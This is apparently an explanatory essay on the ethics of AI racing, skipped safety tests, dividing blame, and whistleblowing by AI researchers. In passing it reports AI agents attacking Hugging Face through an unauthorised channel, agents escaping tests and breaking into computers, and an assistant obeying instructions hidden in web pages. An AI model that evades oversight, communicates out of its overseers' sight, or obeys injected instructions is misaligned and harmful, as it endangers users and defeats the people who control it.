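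A developer has a better excuse if slowing down would put a more dangerous company in the lead. This differs from the claim that someone else would build the system anyway, because here the developer builds it in either case and is deciding only whether to run a test. Suppose its model has a 2% risk of causing a catastrophe if it runs the test and a 3% risk if it doesn't. A careless rival's model would have a 6% risk, and only the model that comes out first is dangerous. The developer is certain to be first if it skips the test. If *q* is the chance that running the test lets the rival get ahead, the total risk with the test is, in percent,

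2(1 − q) + 6q = 2 + 4q.

Skipping the test is safer only if this is more than 3, so *q* has to be more than one in four. That is possible if the rival is two weeks behind. If the rival is six months behind, a two-week test is very unlikely to let it get ahead. The developer also has to be right that the rival is three times as dangerous as itself, and it could easily believe this about a competitor even if it were false.

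Developers also influence the race by how they talk about it. If a company announces that it can't be careful because its rivals won't be, the rivals learn that it doesn't plan to be careful. Politicians' words can also influence the race. The New Indian Express quotes President Trump saying "Whoever wins AI, wins", and points out that in the Leuven model, the larger the winner's advantage, the less room for any agreement.

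Developers could use the same kind of reasoning to excuse other wrongs. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) discuss AI systems that may have interests, such as detailed computer copies of human brains. To make such a system safe, a developer might confine it, watch it constantly and change its goals, all of which could wrong it. They conclude that developers should delay creating these systems unless and until the ethical problems are resolved, though they admit that avoiding such systems altogether may be unrealistic. Companies would themselves make delay unrealistic if each went ahead because it expected the others to.

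### The pledge Anthropic dropped

From 2023, Anthropic had a policy meant to help it resist pressure to race. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contained this pledge.

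PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's main reason for the change. Anthropic wrote that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that the more careful companies would then no longer be able to study how to make AI safe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the company preferred to respond more flexibly rather than bind itself in advance, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

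Anthropic's reason is serious because it concerns other people's safety as well as the company's business. But it is a reason against a long pause when careless rivals are close behind. It is a much weaker reason to shorten a test, and it doesn't apply if Anthropic's own model is as dangerous as the rival model it fears.

Transformer reported in February that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leading team in the race model behaves much like this when everybody knows every team's ability. It takes precautions when it is far enough ahead and drops them when another team catches up, which is when the danger is greatest.

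The old pledge wasn't ideal as assurance either. If Anthropic had stopped, its rivals would have benefited whether or not they stopped too. A promise to pause only if certain rivals also paused would have given them a reason to join in, without requiring Anthropic to let them take the lead. Anthropic's argument for dropping the pledge also leaves out the damage to its credibility, since a company that abandons a promise because it has become inconvenient will find it harder to convince anyone of the next one.

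### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

By September, Anthropic's chief executive wanted the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had begun to help build its successors, and he thought progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. The second is that the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him the danger was near. He worried that within six to twelve months, a similar group of agents might take over a huge number of computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

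He still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when some people called for one. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone effectively or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have had little to study. He compares studying those models to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

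Amodei proposes three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it follows its safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

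Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward", according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Hassabis also promoted his company's proposal for a body to set safety standards for the industry. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and he mentioned that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

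Zuckerberg's example shows that a company can sometimes delay without an agreement. David Sacks, a technology investor and frequent critic of Amodei, told the companies that if they didn't want superintelligence, they could simply agree among themselves not to build it. He said that demanding their preferred regulations first would look like blackmail.

Sacks is right that nothing stops a company from being more careful with its own models. But a company that wants the whole field to have several years to learn how to control AI needs its rivals to slow down too, because otherwise one of them might carry on.

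Developers owe each other assurances such as embedded evaluators, but those evaluators need real access. In December, thezvi wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies hadn't given evaluators everything that employee-like access implied, because they also had trade secrets to protect. Money is another problem. Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. Accenture may do the job well, but a rival would have more confidence in an evaluator that Anthropic didn't pay.

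Anthropic has been trying to start what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", in which companies compete to be responsible. Amodei wrote in November that when recruits choose Anthropic because of some good practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people do. But he admits that this works best when Anthropic is in the lead, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". thezvi doubts that the influence is worth the acceleration, because he thinks that even Anthropic's standards are badly inadequate and that a company in second place could also set a good example.

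In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) accepts that competition is pushing AI companies towards the worst outcomes, but questions whether the industry should police itself. He observes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. A company in the lead has an interest in keeping everyone where they are. That is a good reason to let somebody else set the pace, but a slowdown could be necessary even if Anthropic profits from it.

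### Antitrust law and China

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors because companies often use such agreements to raise prices or keep newcomers out. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to release better models less often, the agreement could hurt customers in much the same way as any other cartel. Amodei therefore wants the government to permit some kinds of coordination. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law to start making its work safer.

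*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, calls the proposed arrangement "a cartel by any other name". He objects to a few dominant Silicon Valley companies setting the rules for the whole world. The American Conservative adds that expensive rules would be hardest on new companies, which can't spread the cost over billions of dollars of sales.

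These are good objections to letting companies decide privately how fast everyone may go. They are less convincing against an agreement that a government supervises and that newcomers can join on the same terms. The legal risk also depends on what the companies agree to do. A joint limit on the power of new models restricts what they can sell, while telling each other about a flaw that lets agents escape from a test does not. A developer can't blame antitrust law for skipping its own tests, because it needs nobody's permission to finish them.

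China raises the fear that someone worse will take the lead, and this rival is outside American law. Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China and protecting models better against theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He hopes these measures would preserve the American lead while the companies slow down.

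Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks which abilities the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. A slightly better model doesn't guarantee victory in a war, since factories, energy and allies matter too. He also asks why we should expect the United States to control AI if it becomes so powerful that none of those things matter.

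It may also be hard to persuade the Chinese government to accept a plan that combines slowing down with holding China back. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology. The United States has since set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a modest step that lets each country warn the other about an accident.

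A treaty to slow AI development would be difficult to check, because from outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where other countries could detect them, but allowed tests underground. The New Indian Express uses this example to question whether anyone could enforce a limit on how fast AI improves itself.

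Competition with China is also a poor excuse for most skipped tests. If American companies are several months ahead, two more weeks of testing would still leave them ahead. The rival a developer worries about in the week before a launch is often another American company, and American law could bind both.

### What delay costs

Caution also harms people if it delays something that would have helped them. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. A patient in the same position today may not care whether a company is slow because of caution or bad management.

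The economic loss could be large too. In *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2025), Amodei suggests that AI could raise economic growth to 10% a year. The interviewer, John Collison, asks whether the real danger is that slightly wrong regulation or slower progress would deprive people of much of this improvement in their lives. The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year and usually grows by about 3%. An extra seven percentage points would be worth over $7 trillion in the first year, and some of that would pay for food, schools and clinics in poor countries.

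The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped devise the race model, gives the most ambitious version of this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness. Everyone alive today will eventually die, and superintelligent machines might find ways to prevent ageing. Suppose a woman has 40 years left to live and a successful superintelligence would give her 1,000. If there is a 50% chance that it kills her immediately, she would still live another 500 years on average. If only the length of her life matters, she should accept the gamble.

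Bostrom's argument depends on his deliberate choice to consider only people who are alive now. If we also count future generations, extinction is a far greater loss, and a delay matters much less by comparison. His earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), was mostly about those future people. It argued that for a utilitarian who counts them, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

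Another weakness of the comparison with surgery is that each patient can accept or refuse the risk, while the farmer in Malawi can't refuse a superintelligence built in San Francisco. She might also prefer 40 fairly certain years to a coin toss between immediate death and a thousand more, which isn't irrational.

Even Bostrom finds that, under many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan is to reach advanced capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Pausing at that point lets researchers test the actual system rather than the weaker ones available years earlier. He warns, though, that badly run pauses could do more harm than good.

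A rough calculation shows why short tests are usually worth doing when the danger is extinction. About 60 million people die each year, or about 2.3 million every two weeks. Suppose a new AI system would prevent every death in the world from the day of its release, which no real system would do. Delaying its release for a two-week test would then mean 2.3 million deaths that the system could have prevented. With just over eight billion people alive, the test would still save more lives than were lost to the delay if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.03 percentage points.

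Skipping a safety test can be justified when the danger is small. A two-week test that would prevent a few embarrassing errors isn't worth running if releasing the system two weeks earlier would save thousands of patients. But the developer needs evidence that the earlier release would save them. A new drug also has to go through clinical trials, so testing a general chatbot for two more weeks may not delay the drug's approval at all.

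The argument that delay harms patients also conflicts with the common argument that rivals would immediately replace a developer that waited. If a competitor would release an equally good model next week, patients lose very little when a developer waits. If nobody else can offer anything similar for a year, patients may lose a lot, but the developer isn't in much danger of losing the race.

When delay is very harmful, developers have a strong reason to do safety work faster. A developer could hire more testers, begin testing while the model is still in training, or give the testers more computing power. It could also release a medical tool early to hospitals that can supervise it while holding back the riskier general model. A company that believes people die because of each day of delay should be especially willing to pay for these measures, since they shorten the wait without skipping the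 tests.

### Learning by release

Another defence of quick releases is that developers can learn some things only once people use the product. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation out of every 100,000. Testers who try 10,000 conversations have only about a 10% chance of seeing it. If a million people each have one conversation on the day of release, about ten will encounter the fault. Users also do things that no tester imagined, such as asking a customer-service chatbot for help with a divorce.

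Gradual releases may help the public too. Teachers can adjust to a model that writes mediocre essays before they have to deal with one that writes excellent ones. If a company kept everything secret for five years and then released a far more powerful system, schools, banks and governments would have to adjust all at once. Amodei's argument about 2023 also supports building models before trying to solve every safety problem, because researchers learned things from later models that they couldn't have learned from earlier ones. But that is mainly a reason to build and study a model, which a company can often do without selling it to everyone.

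David Robinson's objection to OpenAI, that a fix can come too late when a failure is serious, applies here. If one conversation in 100,000 contains working instructions for spreading a disease, and a model has a million conversations a day, ten people have those instructions by the end of the first day.

The chance to learn from a release doesn't justify skipping a test that would have revealed the same problem beforehand. If a developer can find out in its own lab that the bill-paying assistant obeys instructions hidden in web pages, it has no reason to find out from customers who have lost their savings. The argument works better for faults that remain after such tests. A developer can first release the model to 50,000 people, with limits on what it can do. If each of them has one conversation a day, the fault should turn up three or four times in a week.

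To learn much from those conversations, the company also has to record failures, give users an easy way to report them and have staff with the authority to withdraw the model. If it cut monitoring as well as testing, it would learn of the fault from newspapers or the victims' lawyers.

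## Who is at fault when hundreds of people build one system?

A victim can sue the company, but it is harder to say who inside the company did wrong, because each person may have contributed only a little and can point to a colleague who contributed more.

Writing about governments in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. People usually hold either the person at the top or the whole group responsible. The first approach can condemn a minister for something she had no part in, and the second lets the worst offender take no more blame than anyone else. Thompson thought that both distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask what each official had caused and whether she had a good excuse.

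### One release, seven people

Suppose a company builds an assistant that reads patients' messages to their doctors and decides who needs urgent help. Seven people have a part in its release.

| Person | What they know | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Data manager | The old messages she bought include very few from women having heart attacks | Buy more messages, or warn the testers |
| Training researcher | He rewards the assistant for sending fewer healthy people to hospital, and it is becoming more reassuring | Change the reward |
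| Tester | The assistant gets 96% of 1,000 test messages right, but misses 4 of the 20 from women having heart attacks | Put the four misses on the first page of his report |
| Product manager | Patients rarely press the button for speaking to a nurse | Keep the button |
| Executive | The testers want two more weeks | Delay the launch |
| Investor | The company gets his next $200 million only if it launches by June | Extend the deadline |
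| Regulator | The company has filed a form saying that it tested the assistant | Demand the full results |

The tester mentions the four misses in an appendix. The product manager removes the button, and the executive refuses the extra two weeks without asking what they are for. Over the next four months, the assistant tells women who are having heart attacks to rest at home, and nine of them die.

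None of the seven knew everything in the table. The product manager never saw the appendix. If he had, he would probably have kept the button. Similarly, before the attack on Hugging Face, the leaders of OpenAI's July response didn't know how significant the agents' unauthorised channel was.

Once we know what each person knew and could do, we can say quite a lot about who was at fault. *No One to Blame* (2026) argues that when several roles or teams share responsibility within an organisation, accountability can become so diluted that nobody is answerable for the harm, but that seems too pessimistic here.

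### Blaming people for what they knew and could do

The executive had the most power over the launch. Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that an executive who didn't foresee the exact mistake is still at fault if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, as they are when people have strong reasons to hurry. By this standard, she has no excuse even if she didn't know about the heart attacks. When the testers asked for more time, she didn't ask the obvious question of why they needed it, so she was at least negligent.

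The tester knew the most. He couldn't delay the launch, but he could easily have put the misses on the first page. The 96% average hid a failure rate of one in five among patients who could die from a mistake. If he buried the result to avoid an argument, he may be as much to blame as the executive. If his manager told him to leave it out, the manager belongs in the table too.

The product manager should have asked what the button was for before he removed it. The data manager and the training researcher made fairly ordinary choices, since hospitals are crowded and it is sensible to send fewer healthy people there. They were mainly at fault for not warning anyone about the side effects.

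The investor knew almost nothing about the assistant, but he tied $200 million to a deadline and should have expected people to cut corners to meet it. How much we blame the regulator depends on how much time she had. If she had 300 forms to check and one assistant to help her, whoever set her budget is partly responsible.

Some of the seven may object that their choice made no difference. Suppose the launch needed approval from only one of two executives, and both approved it. Either could say the launch would have gone ahead without her. Thompson points out that if we accept this excuse from one person, we have to accept it from the next, until nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if the result would not have happened without it, leaving aside any other act that was enough to produce the result. Without one executive's approval, the launch would have depended on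 the other's, so both approvals count as causes.

Thompson also recommends describing outcomes narrowly, because it is much easier to find the person who removed the nurse button without asking what it was for than to find one person who caused nine deaths.

Blame doesn't have to match the size of the harm. The main objection to blaming individuals is that their faults can seem far too small for the harm, as when the product manager only removed a button. Thompson accepts that a disaster can be worse than everything individuals did wrong put together, and he thinks individual blame reaches its limit here. But a camper who carelessly drops a match may burn down a town, and we can blame him for being careless without pretending he wanted the fire.

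The mismatch matters more when deciding how to compensate the nine families and prevent further harm. The families may need more money than the employees could pay, and dismissing the product manager wouldn't stop his successor from removing another safeguard.

### Blaming the company

The company can pay the families, and it can change how it works. Some philosophers also regard a company as an agent in its own right, which can make decisions that aren't simply those of its members. Christian List and Philip Pettit defend this view with examples like the following. A company releases a product only if it is accurate enough and its safeguards work. Three committee members vote on each question.

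| | Accurate enough? | Safeguards work? | So release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of the three-member committee thinks the product is accurate enough, and a majority thinks the safeguards work. The company therefore follows its own procedure and releases the product, even though two of the members think it shouldn't.

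Thompson doubts that it matters much in practice whether a company is a moral agent. A court can fine it either way, and the fine will deter just as well. He objects only to blaming the company alone, because that either condemns all its members equally or excuses them all. The tester who hid the misses would be in the same position as a colleague who had argued for a delay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes a long dispute over how we can blame a group for what a few members did without being unjust to the rest.

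A fine doesn't avoid this injustice, because it may fall on shareholders who had never heard of the assistant, after the executive has left with her bonus. The committee's members still bear some responsibility, as does whoever chose the voting rule. Ben and Carla each thought the release was a mistake, and either could have said so and asked for another vote.

Investigators who avoid discussing individuals may also learn less. The 9/11 Commission decided not to assign individual blame. It criticised a "failure of imagination" and wrote that "information was not shared". Thompson complains that a reformer can't tell which jobs to change without knowing who failed to share it, though he doesn't insist on publishing names. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack is more useful in this respect, because it distinguishes the on-call staff's decision from the gaps in the company's monitoring.

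### Assigning duties in advance

Thompson's own solution, which he calls "prospective design responsibility", is to give people clear duties before the next disaster. After a failure, investigators should separate individuals' mistakes from faults in how the organisation works. The organisation should then name particular people to watch for such faults and get them corrected. If those people neglect their duty, we will know whom to blame, even if many others contributed to the harm.

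The company with the medical assistant could have appointed a head of release safety. Staff would have had to report every known fault to her, and nobody could have shortened a test or removed a safeguard without her written agreement. She would then have known about both the four misses and the plan to remove the nurse button, and could have seen that they were dangerous together.

Thompson says such overseers need to be independent and well informed. He illustrates this with the explosion on a BP drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, which killed 11 workers and released nearly five million barrels of oil. Investigators found that BP and its contractors had made many decisions that saved time and money but increased the risk. At the time of the explosion, the workers didn't know who was in charge.

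Several government agencies oversaw the drilling, and none had overall authority. The main agency also had to promote the industry it regulated, so the government later split the agency into three. A company creates a similar conflict of interest if it pays its head of release safety a bonus for launching on time.

Independence and knowledge can conflict. The people who know most about drilling have often worked in the industry and tend to share its views. The same is probably true of AI, since most people with close experience of the newest models work, or used to work, for the companies that built them.

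The financial crisis that began in 2007 shows how experts can fail when they aren't independent. Rating agencies told investors how risky various securities were, and gave some of the riskiest their highest rating. Some of their own analysts knew these securities were riskier than that. But investment banks pressed for high ratings, and rating such securities brought in nearly half of Moody's revenue in the year before the collapse. Charlie Bullock has a similar worry about evaluators paid by AI developers.

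The main objection to assigning duties is that a company may appoint someone to take the blame without giving her the power to prevent the harm. The 9/11 Commission proposed a National Intelligence Director who would be personally responsible for coordination. Thompson writes that the office never received enough authority over budgets and staff to do the job. A head of release safety who can only advise the executive would be in much the same position.

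Her colleagues might also become less careful. The data manager, for example, may stop worrying about missing heart attacks because that is now someone else's job. If a second overseer is appointed to watch the first, someone must then watch the second, and so on. Thompson suggests instead that overseers with different tasks work at the same level, and that some of them represent the public, who may notice dangers that experts have learned to accept.

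These problems can make an appointment useless, but a company can avoid the worst of them by letting the overseer stop a launch and still requiring everyone else to report what they know. This doesn't settle who was at fault for the nine deaths, since the company had given nobody that job, but the omission might count against whoever should have created the role.

### How 272 experts divide the responsibility

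Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries who should deal with the dangers of AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. This lets experts change their minds without having to give way to a famous colleague. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

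The experts considered 24 risks, from fraud to AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. For each risk, they rated seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of experts per risk varied from 34 to 163.

Developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies usually received a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5. Members of the public affected by AI usually received 2 or 3, although the experts thought they were among the most exposed to harm. One expert wrote that they "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". The study is inconsistent about the responsibility of people who use AI systems, describing it first as at most moderate and later as moderate to high for many risks.

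There are good reasons not to expect too much of users. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that an organisation that buys an AI system may not know its risks, because suppliers may keep them secret or be unaware of them, and some appear only when parts from different suppliers work together. A doctor who used the medical assistant would have had little chance of finding out how it had performed on 20 test messages.

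Saeri and colleagues define responsibility as a mixture of obligation, ability and causal influence, but they asked for a single rating. An actor can be high on one of these and low on another. A government, for example, may have a strong obligation to stop terrorists from using AI to design weapons, even if it did nothing to cause the danger. A government and a developer that both score 5 may therefore be responsible in different ways.

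The ratings are also about who should address a risk, which is forward-looking responsibility, so a high rating for regulators doesn't mean the regulator in the example was to blame for the nine deaths. The ratings wouldn't help divide the blame inside the company either, because the study treats a developer as one actor. The data manager, training researcher, tester, product manager and executive would all share one score.

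The panel wasn't a random sample of experts. Some nominated themselves, people who worry about AI may have been keener to take part, and 79% came from Europe or North America. A more representative panel could measure expert opinion better, but it couldn't settle who ought to be responsible. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that disagreements about this are largely about values, such as how much weight to give distant causes.

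Still, when several actors are all rated primarily responsible, the safety work may not get done, because developers can wait for governments to act while governments rely on developers' promises.

### Following the intentions

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, tries to divide responsibility by tracing what people intended. He argues that every machine-learning system begins with a human choice about what it should optimise, and that people add further intentions in layers:

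- **Layer 0, the goal.** An investor or developer chooses what the system should optimise.
- **Layer 1, training.** The developer selects the data and shapes the system's behaviour.
- **Layer 2, deployment.** A company, often a different one, chooses the audience, the instructions and the safeguards.
- **Layer 3, use.** A user asks the system to do something.
- **Layer 4, continuing care.** Users and operators watch for harm and correct it.

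At each layer, Hilbert asks whether the choice was the person's or company's own, whether it caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and what share of the responsibility they bear. The more specifically someone intended the harmful output, the more responsible they are.

This helps answer the excuse that nobody can predict what an AI model will say. Hilbert compares a model to a die with an enormous number of sides. Suppose a company sells a six-sided die that explodes if someone rolls five sixes in a row. The chance of this in five rolls is 1 in 7,776, and the company doesn't know which customers will be unlucky. But if a million customers each roll their die five times, about 129 of the dice will explode. The company chose those odds, so not knowing who would be hurt doesn't excuse it.

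Courts already look beyond the company that released a product. Hilbert describes a US lawsuit over a teenager's suicide in which Google remained a defendant, although it wasn't directly involved in releasing the chatbot. Google had allegedly contributed the underlying technology while knowing the risks.

Intentions are a poorer guide to skipped safety work, because often nobody decided to skip it. If no one at a company thinks of testing for heart attacks in women, there may be no intention to trace. Hilbert can still hold the company responsible, since he also asks what it should have known. But then the company's fault is that it neglected a duty to look, and tracing intentions adds little.

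The layers also don't divide responsibility among the people within each one, and hundreds of employees may work on the goal and the training at a single developer. Hilbert admits that how to divide responsibility among many contributors is an unsolved problem, and he looks to other laws for help. Under American law on polluted land, companies that contributed to the pollution can be made to pay for the clean-up unless they show that they weren't responsible. Nuclear operators pay into a common insurance fund. Under similar rules for AI, the nine families could receive compensation before anyone worked out exactly how much each company had contributed.

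### How engineers see their own part

People who build AI systems have often placed the responsibility on others. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) found that the developers it studied, no matter how responsible they felt, left the main responsibility to users. The developers also thought of harm mostly as physical injury and ignored emotional and social effects.

Engineers often assemble AI systems from parts that other people have made, much as a carmaker buys its brakes from a supplier. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues that this division of work can lead people to take responsibility only for the parts they control and overlook harm elsewhere. For example, someone who improves a speech-recognition program may never ask whether a prison will use it to monitor phone calls. To support its argument, the paper cites a 2023 study by David Gray Widder and Dawn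 Nafus based on interviews with 27 AI engineers.

Poor records make this worse. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment, in which every company in the chain can plausibly blame another because it is hard to trace where a failure began.

*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on 57 interviews with 44 AI professionals, 30 held in 2021 and 27 in 2023. The interviewees included managers, data scientists, software engineers and a salesman. When discussing who was responsible for AI's effects on society, they most often pointed to the data. The salesman, Simon, described AI systems as "bits on bits on bits on bits", built by so many people that no one had full accountability.

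When data makes a system biased, somebody chose that data and decided it was good enough. One interviewee, Manish, said much the same to his fellow developers, telling them they couldn't "blindly close" their eyes. On difficult trade-offs, such as accuracy against fairness, participants consistently thought other people or institutions should decide.

Anthis and colleagues found their participants through AI events on LinkedIn and don't claim that the sample represents the profession. The interviews also took place in 2023, earlier than the publication date suggests. ChatGPT was new then, and the participants may see their responsibilities differently now that AI agents have broken into other companies' computers. No large recent survey seems to have asked AI researchers specifically how they divide responsibility for harm.

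These interviews record what people believe about their responsibility, and those beliefs can be wrong. A driver may sincerely think the other car caused the crash and still be at fault. But the beliefs help predict where safety work will go undone. If the person training a model expects the testers to catch every problem, and the testers expect the customer to do it, all three can miss a dangerous fault.

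*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes such beliefs at one organisation, where "RAI" stands for responsible AI. In 2023 the researchers observed about 22 hours of meetings and working sessions there and interviewed five staff. A team at the organisation used forms, training and personal help to encourage data scientists to think about possible harm. Most did as little of this as they could. When the researchers asked one data scientist about the risks of a project, the immediate reply was that there weren't any.

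Nahar and colleagues then tried to change this kind of response in a study with 29 practitioners. They used AI to write vivid stories about how each participant's own system might hurt someone. In one sample story, an AI system that schedules repairs neglects a lift because only one disabled employee uses it, and he is trapped inside for hours. Participants who read such stories spent about ten times as long looking for possible harms as those who read ordinary ones, and they thought of more kinds of harm.

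The study measured only immediate reactions, so the participants may have gone back to their old habits afterward. But it suggests that many people who overlook a danger could have noticed it with a little help. This makes "it never crossed my mind" a weaker excuse for a company, which can afford to give its staff that help. It may still be a fair excuse for a junior employee whose managers asked her to think only about the deadline.

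Some employees act on the problems they notice. Erik, a participant in the study by Anthis and colleagues, worked for a company that a government had asked to automate decisions about university scholarships. He told the government he thought this was a very bad idea, and says he was the one who blocked it.

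## What should a researcher do who thinks the safety work is inadequate?

A researcher who thinks her company is skipping safety work can object internally, refuse a task, organise with colleagues, tell a regulator or the public, or leave. Each of these is usually harder on her than the one before, so she should normally start with the first that has a real chance of working. A month of internal memos won't stop a dangerous release that is due in a few days, so in that case she may have to start with a later option.

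### Objecting and refusing

The people who can delay a launch may not know what the researcher knows, so she has good reason to tell them. The tester of the medical assistant might have prevented nine deaths by moving his finding of four missed heart attacks to the first page of his report. The researcher's objection will be hardest to ignore if she names the missing test, describes what could go wrong and asks for a written answer. An executive who has given one can't later claim not to have been told, and the researcher will have a record if she needs to take the matter further.

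The main risk is that the company ignores her or gets rid of her. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January, within weeks of her objecting to a risky launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and most of her former colleagues probably can't either, so some may keep quiet in case she was dismissed for objecting.

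Refusing a task goes further, because the researcher stops contributing to what she thinks is wrong. If the junior engineer who removed the payment confirmation had known about the testers' memo, she would have had good reason to refuse. She could still have offered to do the rest of her work, so that her manager couldn't easily call her disloyal.

After the bombing of Hiroshima, a researcher at an aircraft company asked the mathematician Norbert Wiener for a copy of an old paper. Wiener refused, saying he would no longer share work that might help anyone bomb defenceless people. He admitted that the man could get the paper elsewhere, but by publishing his reply in the *Atlantic Monthly*, he could ask other scientists to consider whom they were helping.

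Wiener was a professor, so the aircraft company couldn't dismiss him. An American AI company can usually dismiss an employee who disobeys an order unless the order is illegal, and most orders to skip safety work are legal. The employee's manager can also give the task to another engineer. That is harder when several people refuse. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that a group of engineers in Google's cloud division had refused to build a security feature that would have helped the company win sensitive military contracts, and that Google postponed it.

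### Acting with colleagues

A company can replace one engineer much more easily than half a department. OpenAI's staff showed this in November 2023, when more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors who had removed Sam Altman resigned. Altman was back within days. Researchers who want more safety work could make the same threat, although OpenAI's staff weren't asking for that and many of them had shares they hoped to sell.

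"Pacing the Frontier", the open letter of July 2026, used very little of this power. More than 1,300 employees had signed it by September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*), including Meta's chief scientist (Fortune, 2026) and OpenAI's head of safety. But Anthropic endorsed it too (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*), and a letter that a chief executive signs alongside his staff puts little pressure on him. The letter makes its request to the US government and doesn't commit any signatory to stop work if the government does nothing. It may still have helped by showing worried employees how many colleagues agreed with them.

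The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff is aimed more directly at employers. According to The Irish Times, it seeks to create stronger safeguards and help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it in September. She told people thinking of leaving to also consider "how to use your leverage in staying".

A researcher could, for example, sign a promise to stop working on a release if the company breaks its own published safety framework, but only if at least 200 colleagues have signed too. She doesn't have to risk her job alone, and the executives know in advance that breaking the framework would lose them the signers' work on the release. This is the assurance game again, with employees as the players.

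Protesting as a group doesn't always protect employees. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 employees after protests against its cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. American labour law protects many employees who act together over their own working conditions, but it mostly excludes managers and may not cover protests about danger to the public. People may also get used to protests. In September some AI workers joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed.

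### When must a researcher tell outsiders?

The philosopher Richard De George proposed the best-known conditions for whistleblowing, which he applied to the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. In his view, an employee may go public when three things are true:

1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
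2. She has reported the danger to her immediate superior and made her moral concern clear.
3. Her superior has done nothing effective, and she has tried the other channels inside the company, up to the board if necessary.

She is required to go public only if two more things are true:

4. She has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right about the danger.
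5. She has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change, and the chance of success is worth the risk to herself.

De George concluded that Ford's engineers had no duty to go public about the Pinto.

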